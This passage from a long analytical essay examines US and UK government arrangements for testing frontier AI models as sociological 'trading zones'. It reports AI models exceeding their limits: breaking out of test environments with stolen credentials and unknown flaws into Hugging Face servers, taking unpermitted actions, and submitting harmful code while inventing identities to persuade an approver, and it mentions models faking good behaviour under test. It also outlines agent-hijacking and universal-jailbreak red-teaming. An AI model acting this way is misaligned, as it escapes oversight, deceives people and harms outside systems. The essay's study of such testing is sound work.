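
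The expectation for deliverables rests on narrower evidence, mainly the Cardiff group's trouble with its software firm. The contract itself may be durable. A company can renew it every year with a supplier who never changes the company's mind, and the contract would then survive without much exchange between them.

The evidence about boundary objects is somewhat better. Shrimpers need a working net on every trip and the agency has a continuing duty to protect turtles, so both sides stayed interested in the device. The survey net was a single design job, and there was less to discuss once the councils had approved it. The Berkeley museum also supports the distinction between a recurring need and a single job, since its specimens remained useful for decades. An object that both sides must keep revising should therefore keep them working together longer than one they finish.

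The expectation about interactional expertise rests mainly on the trawl panel, which is only one failure. Ambassadors and referred experts can also become unnecessary through success, as in gravitational-wave physics. Departures are the more obvious risk, since a group that relies on two or three fluent people can lose its understanding in a single season. The Georgia case suggests that giving the go-between a permanent post in an institution neither side controls could partly remedy this. But the trawl panel's fluent members left because their advice had stopped mattering, which a permanent post would not have solved.

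Neither fishery became an interlanguage zone, so the expectation about how long such zones last rests mainly on two of Galison's examples. String theorists and geometers soon had joint graduate programmes, and neutronics largely failed. The comparison is slightly biased towards fields that lasted, because those leave departments and textbooks for historians to find, while many failed fields must have left almost nothing.

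The expectation for subversive zones has the weakest basis. It follows mostly from the definition, with some support from a few months of the trawl panel's history. Such a zone could look very stable, with regular meetings and no disagreements, because the weaker side has learned to raise only the points that the stronger side recognises. The test is whether the stronger side has changed anything because of the weaker one.

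These signs can appear well before a collaboration ends. The trawl panel had its first serious breach about two and a half years after its first meeting, recovered within months, and collapsed two years later. A collaboration that looks healthy after two years may not yet have faced a decision that one side would rather make alone.

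## US government agreements to test AI companies' models

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a new US government institute test their models before release. The arrangement has outlasted the administration that set it up, and the institute has been renamed twice. Since June 2026 a second arrangement has run alongside it, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models can hack well enough to need special handling. Companies hand over unreleased models under both arrangements, but the two probably belong to different types of trading zone.

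### The 2024 agreements

The US AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement methods and technical standards. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also work with each company on research into measuring capabilities and risks, and into reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

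NIST never released the memoranda. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore don't know how long the testers could keep a model, how much of its internals they could inspect, or whether a company could block publication of a bad result.

Both companies had reasons to want the deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed it and said such testing should happen at the national level. California's legislature was passing its AI safety bill, SB 1047, that same week, and a company that disliked the prospect of fifty state regulators could gain from having a single federal tester. The bill was a kind of pressure, but it came from a state, and signing with the institute would not have exempted any company from the state's law.

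Much of the federal pressure disappeared in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order. That order had imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, as the law firm Linklaters notes. The institute narrowly avoided large cuts by the new administration's cost-cutting office, and it was absent from an international AI summit in Paris. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the name that officials were expected to choose. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

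Its duties stayed mostly the same after the name change. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, and SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, lists voluntary agreements with developers among CAISI's tasks. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the "core mission under a new name". A test that became public that September suggests that the mission did continue.

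### How CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could operate a computer for a user. It could open websites, fill in forms and act inside accounts the user had logged in to. An attacker who took control of it could therefore do much more harm than one who tricked a chatbot into giving a bad answer.

CAISI's team had early access to OpenAI's agent, which helped them learn how the system was built before they attacked the released version. They found two previously unreported security flaws. The flaws looked useless at first because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The testers got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Under some conditions, the combined attack would have let an outsider control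 the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's account. British government testers were meanwhile examining whether people could get past the safeguards against biological misuse.

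The public account of the test comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so the company chose what to reveal, and a flaw it fixed in a day was easy to disclose. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. But NIST (2025) endorsed both companies' accounts and pointed readers to them, crediting its own research with concrete security improvements. The agency would be unlikely to endorse the accounts if they were badly wrong.

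This was real exchange, since the testers' work changed the product. It is hard to imagine buying that work under a specification, because nobody could have known in advance to order an attack that combines these two flaws with a hijacking. The Cardiff sociologists could not specify their software for the same reason. The exchange happened eight months after Trump revoked the order that led to the institute's creation.

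### More companies, and a narrower subject

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing in more detail than the 2024 announcement did, but the agreements are again unpublished.

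CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on advanced models that the companies had not released. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards can make a model refuse questions about weapons that it could otherwise answer, so testers can't judge its abilities from refusals alone. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and a task force of government specialists in AI and national security regularly gave feedback. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

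CAISI partly works as a go-between. A government specialist in cyberattacks or weapons can learn from CAISI's staff what a model can do, without having to learn how a particular AI company works. The Japanese–Portuguese interpreters at the Brazilian steelworks played a similar role for the engineers there.

The subject had narrowed, though. In 2024 the institute wanted to study "a range of risk areas" and advance safe and trustworthy AI. The 2026 announcement concerned national security and what the government could learn about international competition in AI. A company and a tester can keep talking after such a change, but they may stop discussing some topics, and outsiders would have no way to tell which.

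### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. The administration had previously considered a 90-day review of new models, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The order shortened this to 30 days and made participation voluntary.

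*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers only one danger in any detail, hacking. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet this definition after consulting the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

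A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The partners would get the model early, partly so that companies running power grids, banks or hospitals could find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers had the same tool.

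The order counts the 30 days of access back from a model's release to trusted partners, which would normally come before its public release, though press reports often describe the period as a month before public release. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

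The order does not mention CAISI. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role in the overall work but is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult about which models are covered. So CAISI, the agency with the most published experience of testing AI models, has no guaranteed part in that decision, though the NSA could ask for its help.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that if the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, nobody outside could catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres which already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, with government agencies still making the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not take money from the companies they would assess. But the department that sponsors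 them also includes the NSA, so the proposal protects against the companies' influence better than against the government's.

The fisheries agency also set and applied its own standard for turtle excluder devices, but shrimpers knew the figure and could invent a device that met it. An AI company that doesn't know the threshold can't do this. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its result but cannot count on learning the reasons for it.

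There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark's questions and threshold secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on published questions, and other governments would be interested in a detailed list of what the NSA considers dangerous. The later dispute was about the procedure around the benchmark, where the case for secrecy is weaker.

### Models that left their test environments

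The summer of 2026 made the case for careful testing in an unexpected way, because several of the worst incidents happened during tests.

In July, an OpenAI model undergoing an evaluation searched for secret information it could use to cheat. It used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to find a way to run its own commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says its security team noticed the activity, and Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then confirmed its models had broken into outside systems three times. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. In its assessment that month, Anthropic found that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

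In British government tests of hacking ability, agents had permission to attack a simulated network but nothing outside it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two actions it had no permission to take. According to OpenAI, one was to reuse an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use their open internet connection, and the British institute thinks this may have contributed.

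The people who set up such a test need to know what a model will try if nobody has told it not to, and the developer's engineers probably know this better than a government tester. The developer, however, may not know how the tester's network is connected. Simply handing over a model and a report is therefore riskier than it used to be, and the incidents are a reason for closer contact between the two staffs.

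It is less clear that the incidents produced any collaboration. The fisheries research suggests that a crisis can start a collaboration that one side has been blocking, but CAISI had already been testing models for almost two years, and Trump had signed the order the month before the Hugging Face break-in. The framework followed in August, in line with the deadline he had set in June. The incidents more plausibly explain why Trump asked AI companies in September to sign a voluntary self-policing pact, and why CAISI has since issued NIST guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

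### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced in early August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August officials went through the framework with industry staff, including some from Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

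Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It does not cover open models. During the 30 days, only some employees can use a model, which must be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials from several offices take part in the review. They also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, since an early version might behave differently from the public release.

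| Arrangement | Who tests | What, and when | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memoranda | The US institute, working with its British counterpart | Major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, before and after release | Unknown; the memoranda are unpublished |
| CAISI agreements of 2026 | The centre, with evaluators from other agencies | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Unknown; in practice both sides have published some findings |
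| Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the benchmark; the NSA director decides what is covered | Hacking ability, with access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The benchmark is classified; officials share assessments "as appropriate" |
| August 2026 framework | Officials from several offices | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | Unknown; the order calls for nondisclosure terms |

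The last column is the least satisfactory, and it matters for classification. A tester who is allowed to publish can embarrass a company without its permission, while one who isn't must rely on persuasion or whatever power the rest of the government is willing to use.

Critics quickly objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and said that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).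 The White House had still not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Protect Democracy agreed in September to narrow its request. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite the agreement. The government did have to list the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the letter and index, reports 30 records covering 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government identified as its record about legal authority.

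The other 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners that could have a covered model before release. The government said it took these names from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. This exchange was therefore under way by late June, more than a month before the framework was complete.

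The government said it withheld the records because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", the customer lists were confidential business information, and the draft order was protected legal and presidential advice. It also relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information. The case for withholding the customer lists seems strong, because a published list of the banks and utilities testing a powerful hacking model would help criminals, and companies would probably share less if their rivals could read it.

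The case for hiding the seven-page framework is harder to judge. In August The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Either that report was wrong or the government later classified at least part of the framework.

Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing, but it objects that officials working under unpublished rules can favour some companies and punish others without anyone outside being able to show it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Allen also says that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products. The order doesn't give it that power. The messages to companies support the narrower claim that it has been deciding which customers get a covered model early. Those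 decisions could still be worth a lot of money to a developer, and to a customer that gets months of warning about its own weaknesses when a competitor gets none.

### Voluntary for whom?

Up to May 2026, companies could apparently refuse CAISI's testing with fairly little consequence. Those already taking part continued after the Biden order ended, and three more joined under an administration that disliked regulating AI. Both sides understood the purpose of the testing and had technical staff who could debate the findings. They shared the models but used them differently. For example, OpenAI wanted to sell ChatGPT Agent, while CAISI wanted to attack and measure it. The model therefore qualifies as a boundary object, and the collaboration was a fractionated trading zone.

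The collaboration may also have been an interactional-expertise zone. CAISI's staff evidently knew enough about AI agents to combine a hijacking with ordinary software flaws, so they could do part of the developers' security work themselves, not just discuss it fluently. But there is too little public information to settle this. There is no sign that the two groups were merging. The safest classification is a boundary-object zone from August 2024 to at least May 2026.

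The trusted-partner process looks different. In its favour, the order rules out a licence, and the three largest participants commented on the draft. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the government as inviting companies rather than compelling them. If the earlier plan was for 90 days, the 30-day limit suggests that companies bargained successfully.

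The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), however, calls the framework voluntary "with mandatory implications" in the title of its analysis of the order. The Mondaq commentary suggests that participation may become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Protect Democracy's lawsuit refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government is also a major customer for AI, and its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use showed other companies that they could lose business if they disagreed with it.

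Damage to reputation doesn't count as coercion, any more than good publicity does. Secrecy isn't coercion either, because a company can freely agree to a test without knowing what is in it. The threat of regulation is a stronger argument, but Trump's postponement of the order suggests that he was reluctant to regulate, so the threat may not have been very credible. Procurement is the strongest of the four arguments, although there is no public evidence that an official linked a contract to participation in this framework.

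The customer lists may matter more than any of them. Once a company has told the White House whom it wants to supply, and the White House has replied with the names it approves, the company can still supply someone else, but it would be defying an office that knows its customers. Outsiders can't read the rules, and the order gives the company no right to sue.

The classification also depends on whether understanding and methods pass in both directions, as they did in wartime radar, and secrecy does affect that. The company knows the general purpose, but the government keeps the benchmark. The company supplies a model and a list and gets back a decision, which is close to the black box of an enforced zone.

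The trusted-partner process is probably an enforced zone, with perhaps a two-in-three chance that this is right. The record supports that label from 25 June 2026 at the earliest, the date of the first known message. The label would be wrong if the companies' engineers have been working closely with the NSA on the benchmark, which is possible and would be secret. The clearest evidence would come from a company that declined to take part, or that supplied a model to a partner the government had not cleared. If the company suffered no consequences, the arrangement is voluntary. There seems to be no public case of either so far.

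CAISI's testing may not have become a different type of trading zone on that date. Engineers at the centre may still be trading findings with engineers at the companies while more senior people negotiate over customers. These negotiations risk displacing the exchange of findings, because a company that expects the NSA's decision to determine its release date has less reason to spend time working with CAISI, which can only advise.

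### What survived, and the autumn of 2026

The CAISI collaboration proved durable in 2025, by the definition used here. The president who had ordered the work left office, his successor revoked the order, and the institute was renamed and nearly lost much of its funding. By May 2026, Chris Fall was running it in place of Elizabeth Kelly, the director who signed the first agreements. Real exchange continued through these changes, as the repair to ChatGPT Agent shows, whereas exchange on the trawl panel stopped even though the panel kept its name.

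This fits the expected pattern for a boundary-object zone, because both sides have a recurring need for the models. Companies release new models every few months, each one raises new security questions, and the government wants to know what each can do. The fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because the outcome was already known. The companies may also have wanted good relations with whoever was in power.

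The centre has become weaker since then. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report by Garance Burke that ABC News published on 8 November, describes a division without a permanent leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By the time of the report it had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name probably follows from Trump's order of 29 September that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards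 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's main contact for testing, so we can learn even less from this renaming than from the first.

More importantly, Burke wrote that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that political staff would soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

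An informal reporting line to the White House does not by itself take any model away from CAISI's testers, and a small division that the president's staff listen to could have more influence over companies than an independent one that they ignore. But in 2025 a CAISI engineer who found a flaw could tell OpenAI and expect a fix the next day. If a White House office now wants to see findings before the company does, the exchange becomes slower and the company's engineers may become more guarded. The trawl panel ran into similar trouble once decisions moved elsewhere. The reporting line may turn out to be just a weekly phone call, and there is no public evidence that these problems have occurred at CAISI.

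Burke also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed had stopped appearing. But CAISSI has a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks open for public comment until 22 February 2027, and its website features GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The centre seems to have stopped reporting only on American companies' models. Those reports would show whether the testers still find problems and the companies still fix them, so it has become much harder for outsiders to check whether the collaboration is still active.

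By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, a sign that it still has some value. Companies rarely lobby to expand an agency that inspects them. OpenAI may have found the testing useful, or it may prefer a technical agency that reports flaws privately over alternatives such as state regulators and the NSA. Either motive gives it a reason to keep cooperating, whoever is president.

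The people on the government's side keep changing. In late November the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, was due to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office while the nominee for the permanent job awaited Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). That office holds the customer lists and wrote the letter refusing to release the framework. An enforced zone can easily survive such a change, since companies only need to learn who should receive the next list. CAISSI's testing depends more on people who know each other's work, but CAISSI has had at least three directors since 2024 and now has only an acting one.

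## The UK AI Security Institute's early access to models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, has worked on many of the same models as American testers, with more staff and far more money. It has no regulatory power, and no British law requires companies to give it their models. Even so, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an interview reported by Sandle for Reuters that by August 2026 the institute was getting almost every Western frontier model before release. The next month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them.

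### Promises instead of a law

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. That autumn the government sent Anthropic questions about its safety policies. Anthropic's answers, published as *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, covered nine areas, including model evaluations and information sharing. In November Sunak announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. All three companies agreed to give the government access to their models for research into risks, according to Newsio's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco* (2024).

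Later documents made these promises more formal but not binding. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, signed in July 2025, lists things the collaboration "may include", such as a programme for sharing technical information. The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and leaves future procurement decisions open, so OpenAI could not count on government sales in return.

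Google DeepMind went further in December 2025 with a research agreement that provides for shared data and joint publications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Fortune (2025) asked whether the institute could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac of Google DeepMind did not answer directly, but said that the research was separate from the company's other dealings with the institute and that no money changed hands. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Microsoft signed an agreement with the institute in May 2026.

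Accounts differ on how much the companies reveal. The AI Security Institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers get no information about how companies train their top models. Both could be roughly right if companies explain their safeguards in detail but don't disclose their training methods. The two tests that companies have described most fully are consistent with this.

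### Three months on the same safeguards

In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping people misuse biology. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on a range of forbidden requests instead of just one.

The institute's testers had more access than an ordinary attacker, who sees little more than a refusal. According to OpenAI, they received unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI disabled the system that would have banned their accounts, and it could switch off individual protections to let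 them examine the others.

The two teams met about once a week. Testers would break a prototype, engineers would strengthen it, and the testers would try again, sometimes on a configuration OpenAI had built in response to their last results. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the software, and others led OpenAI to enforce its policies differently or retrain its classifiers, the programs that sort dangerous text from harmless text. Because they tested more than the model, the testers also found gaps in the product's setup through which harmful material could pass without triggering moderation.

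OpenAI learned where its product was weak and gained working attacks to test its monitoring against. UK AISI learned how a company builds a layered defence and how much effort it takes to defeat one. By the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded. This information is more useful to a government than a pass or a fail, although it comes from OpenAI's description of its own product. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* supports the account and confirms that the testers had non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

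Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar exchange over the classifiers that protect its Claude models. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful interactions, though Anthropic does not specify whether the testers were from the US, the UK or both. The company then restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. The teams were in daily contact at critical times.

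Both companies concluded that long collaborations find more than single tests do. This is probably much of the reason the exchange continues. Testers who already know a company's safeguards can start the next round where the last one stopped, and a company that dropped them would have to teach new testers. The exchange has also outlasted the people who began it. Britain has had two more prime ministers since Sunak, and in the spring of 2026 the institute was still breaking safeguards and companies were still reporting their fixes to it.

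### Referred experts or employees?

The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It now lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff with experience from companies, universities and nonprofits. There seems to be no public count of how many of them came from AI companies.

Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist until some time in 2026, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Leung and Irving, at least, fit the definition of referred experts, since they learned how AI companies work by working in them and then took that knowledge into government.

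Referred expertise fits Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, less well. He joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. AI companies also employ people to break safeguards, so Davies has contributory expertise in work that both sides do. The same is probably true of many of his colleagues, including some who used to work for the companies. Somebody who attacked models for OpenAI and now attacks them for the government is doing much the same job. Referred expertise therefore explains the institute's leadership, and perhaps why companies trusted the institute early on, better than it explains the daily testing.

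However, testing safeguards is only part of what an AI company does. UK AISI does not build frontier models, but its staff have to discuss them with people who do. The companies' engineers have to follow arguments from specialists in fields such as intelligence analysis, one of the kinds of expertise Anthropic values in its government partners. Each side can talk competently about work it could not do itself. The collaboration is therefore best classified as an interactional-expertise zone from May 2025 onwards, with perhaps a three-in-four chance that this is right.

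The model under test is a boundary object here, as it is for CAISI. But the two sides did more than use it separately, since they needed weekly meetings about the monitor's reasoning. CAISI may deserve the same classification as UK AISI, since Anthropic's account covers both institutes, but less is public about CAISI's staff and meetings. The joint publications planned with Google DeepMind could be an early sign that the groups are merging. For now they look distinct, and UK AISI still publishes findings that embarrass the companies.

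Pay is a weak point. Staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers for what some of them call a government "tour of duty". People who join on those terms eventually leave, and the collaboration depends on replacing them with people who are equally fluent.

### The American request

In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

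The US government began to restrict access in June. It temporarily limited exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request to OpenAI the first of its kind before a launch. British testers still got Mythos 5, which Anthropic had otherwise limited to selected American organisations.

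Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. The Financial Times reported that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason at the time.

The institute's own tests may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. That summer, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and invented identities to persuade the person who had to approve it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Anthropic then paused some outside tests of hacking ability. But the company reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable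 American organisations, which suggests that nationality mattered more than safety procedures.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official also told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

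That last claim is hard to check. Only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would be consistent with the policy if American testers had gone first. Going second is much less serious than being shut out, as long as there is time left before the launch. If there isn't, British testers can still find flaws, but too late for the company to repair its safeguards before anyone uses the model.

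The White House then reversed its decision, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for this behind the scenes. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to questions from Reuters, according to its story *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The reversal came about six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, too late for the institute to test that model beforehand. Testing has probably resumed, but none of these reports names a model that the institute has tested since.

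### A third party with more power

Before September, this collaboration showed none of the early signs that preceded the trawl panel's collapse. The fluent people on the British side could see the data, and companies changed their products because of what those people found. There was no known quarrel over who made decisions. The exchange was still interrupted because a government outside it had more influence over the companies than Britain did.

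The two-by-two table has no category for such a government. Here both sides were willing to cooperate but were pressed not to, and whether the groups would eventually merge had no bearing on the request. In the trawl case, outsiders also applied pressure when members of Congress pushed government scientists into talking to fishers. That case can be classified as an enforced zone because the pressure started an exchange, but when pressure stops an exchange, there is no trading zone to classify.

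The 2007 paper's idea of nested zones helps a little. One could treat the British tests as a small zone inside the larger relationship between American AI companies and their government. That shows where to look for pressure, but a zone inside another is not necessarily subject to its power, so an analyst also needs to know what the outside party controls. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was deciding which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration could also restrict exports and withhold contracts. UK AISI could offer good test results, but these gave no protection against any of those measures.

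Good relations with its American counterpart, CAISI, did not protect the institute either. The two institutes had agreed in 2024 to share information and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. In 2025 NIST credited the UK institute with helping to carry out the evaluations that led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the request came from a White House office, and there is no public sign that CAISI had a say in it.

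Some critics think Britain should stop relying on companies' goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In August Narayan had said that the government would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped being enough. A British law could penalise companies that refuse testing, and a company afraid of losing British customers might argue harder in Washington. But the law could not lift an American export restriction, so a company might have to choose which government to disobey. The European Union already has a binding AI law, yet its cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months to test Mythos 5 and still did not have Mythos 5.1 in September. This is only weak evidence against a British law, because the agency does not enforce the EU's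 AI law.

The type of zone may still affect how well a collaboration recovers. After six weeks, the people who understood the companies' safeguards presumably still worked at the institute. After a year, their knowledge would be several models out of date, and a capped salary would be less attractive without early access to the most advanced systems. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued in September that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal counts against the strongest version of that prediction, but the White House could still make the same request again.

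## External evaluators and auditors hired by AI companies

Looking back on their trouble with the Cardiff software firm, Collins and colleagues think they confused deliverables with referred expertise. They had bought a program, but they needed someone who would bring programming skill into the team and keep adjusting the program as its purpose became clearer. They therefore advise absorbing expertise rather than buying it when nobody can fully specify it in advance.

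AI companies face the same choice when they ask outsiders to examine their models. Part of the work is easy to specify. A company can order a score on a fixed set of biology questions, and the contractor doesn't need to know why the company wants it. But if the company wants to know whether a model might quietly work against it, nobody can write the full list of tests beforehand, because the most worrying behaviour may be something neither side has thought of. A model may also fake good behaviour while it is being trained or tested. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company counts an understanding of such failures as part of the expertise an evaluator needs. Specifications also age quickly, since AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

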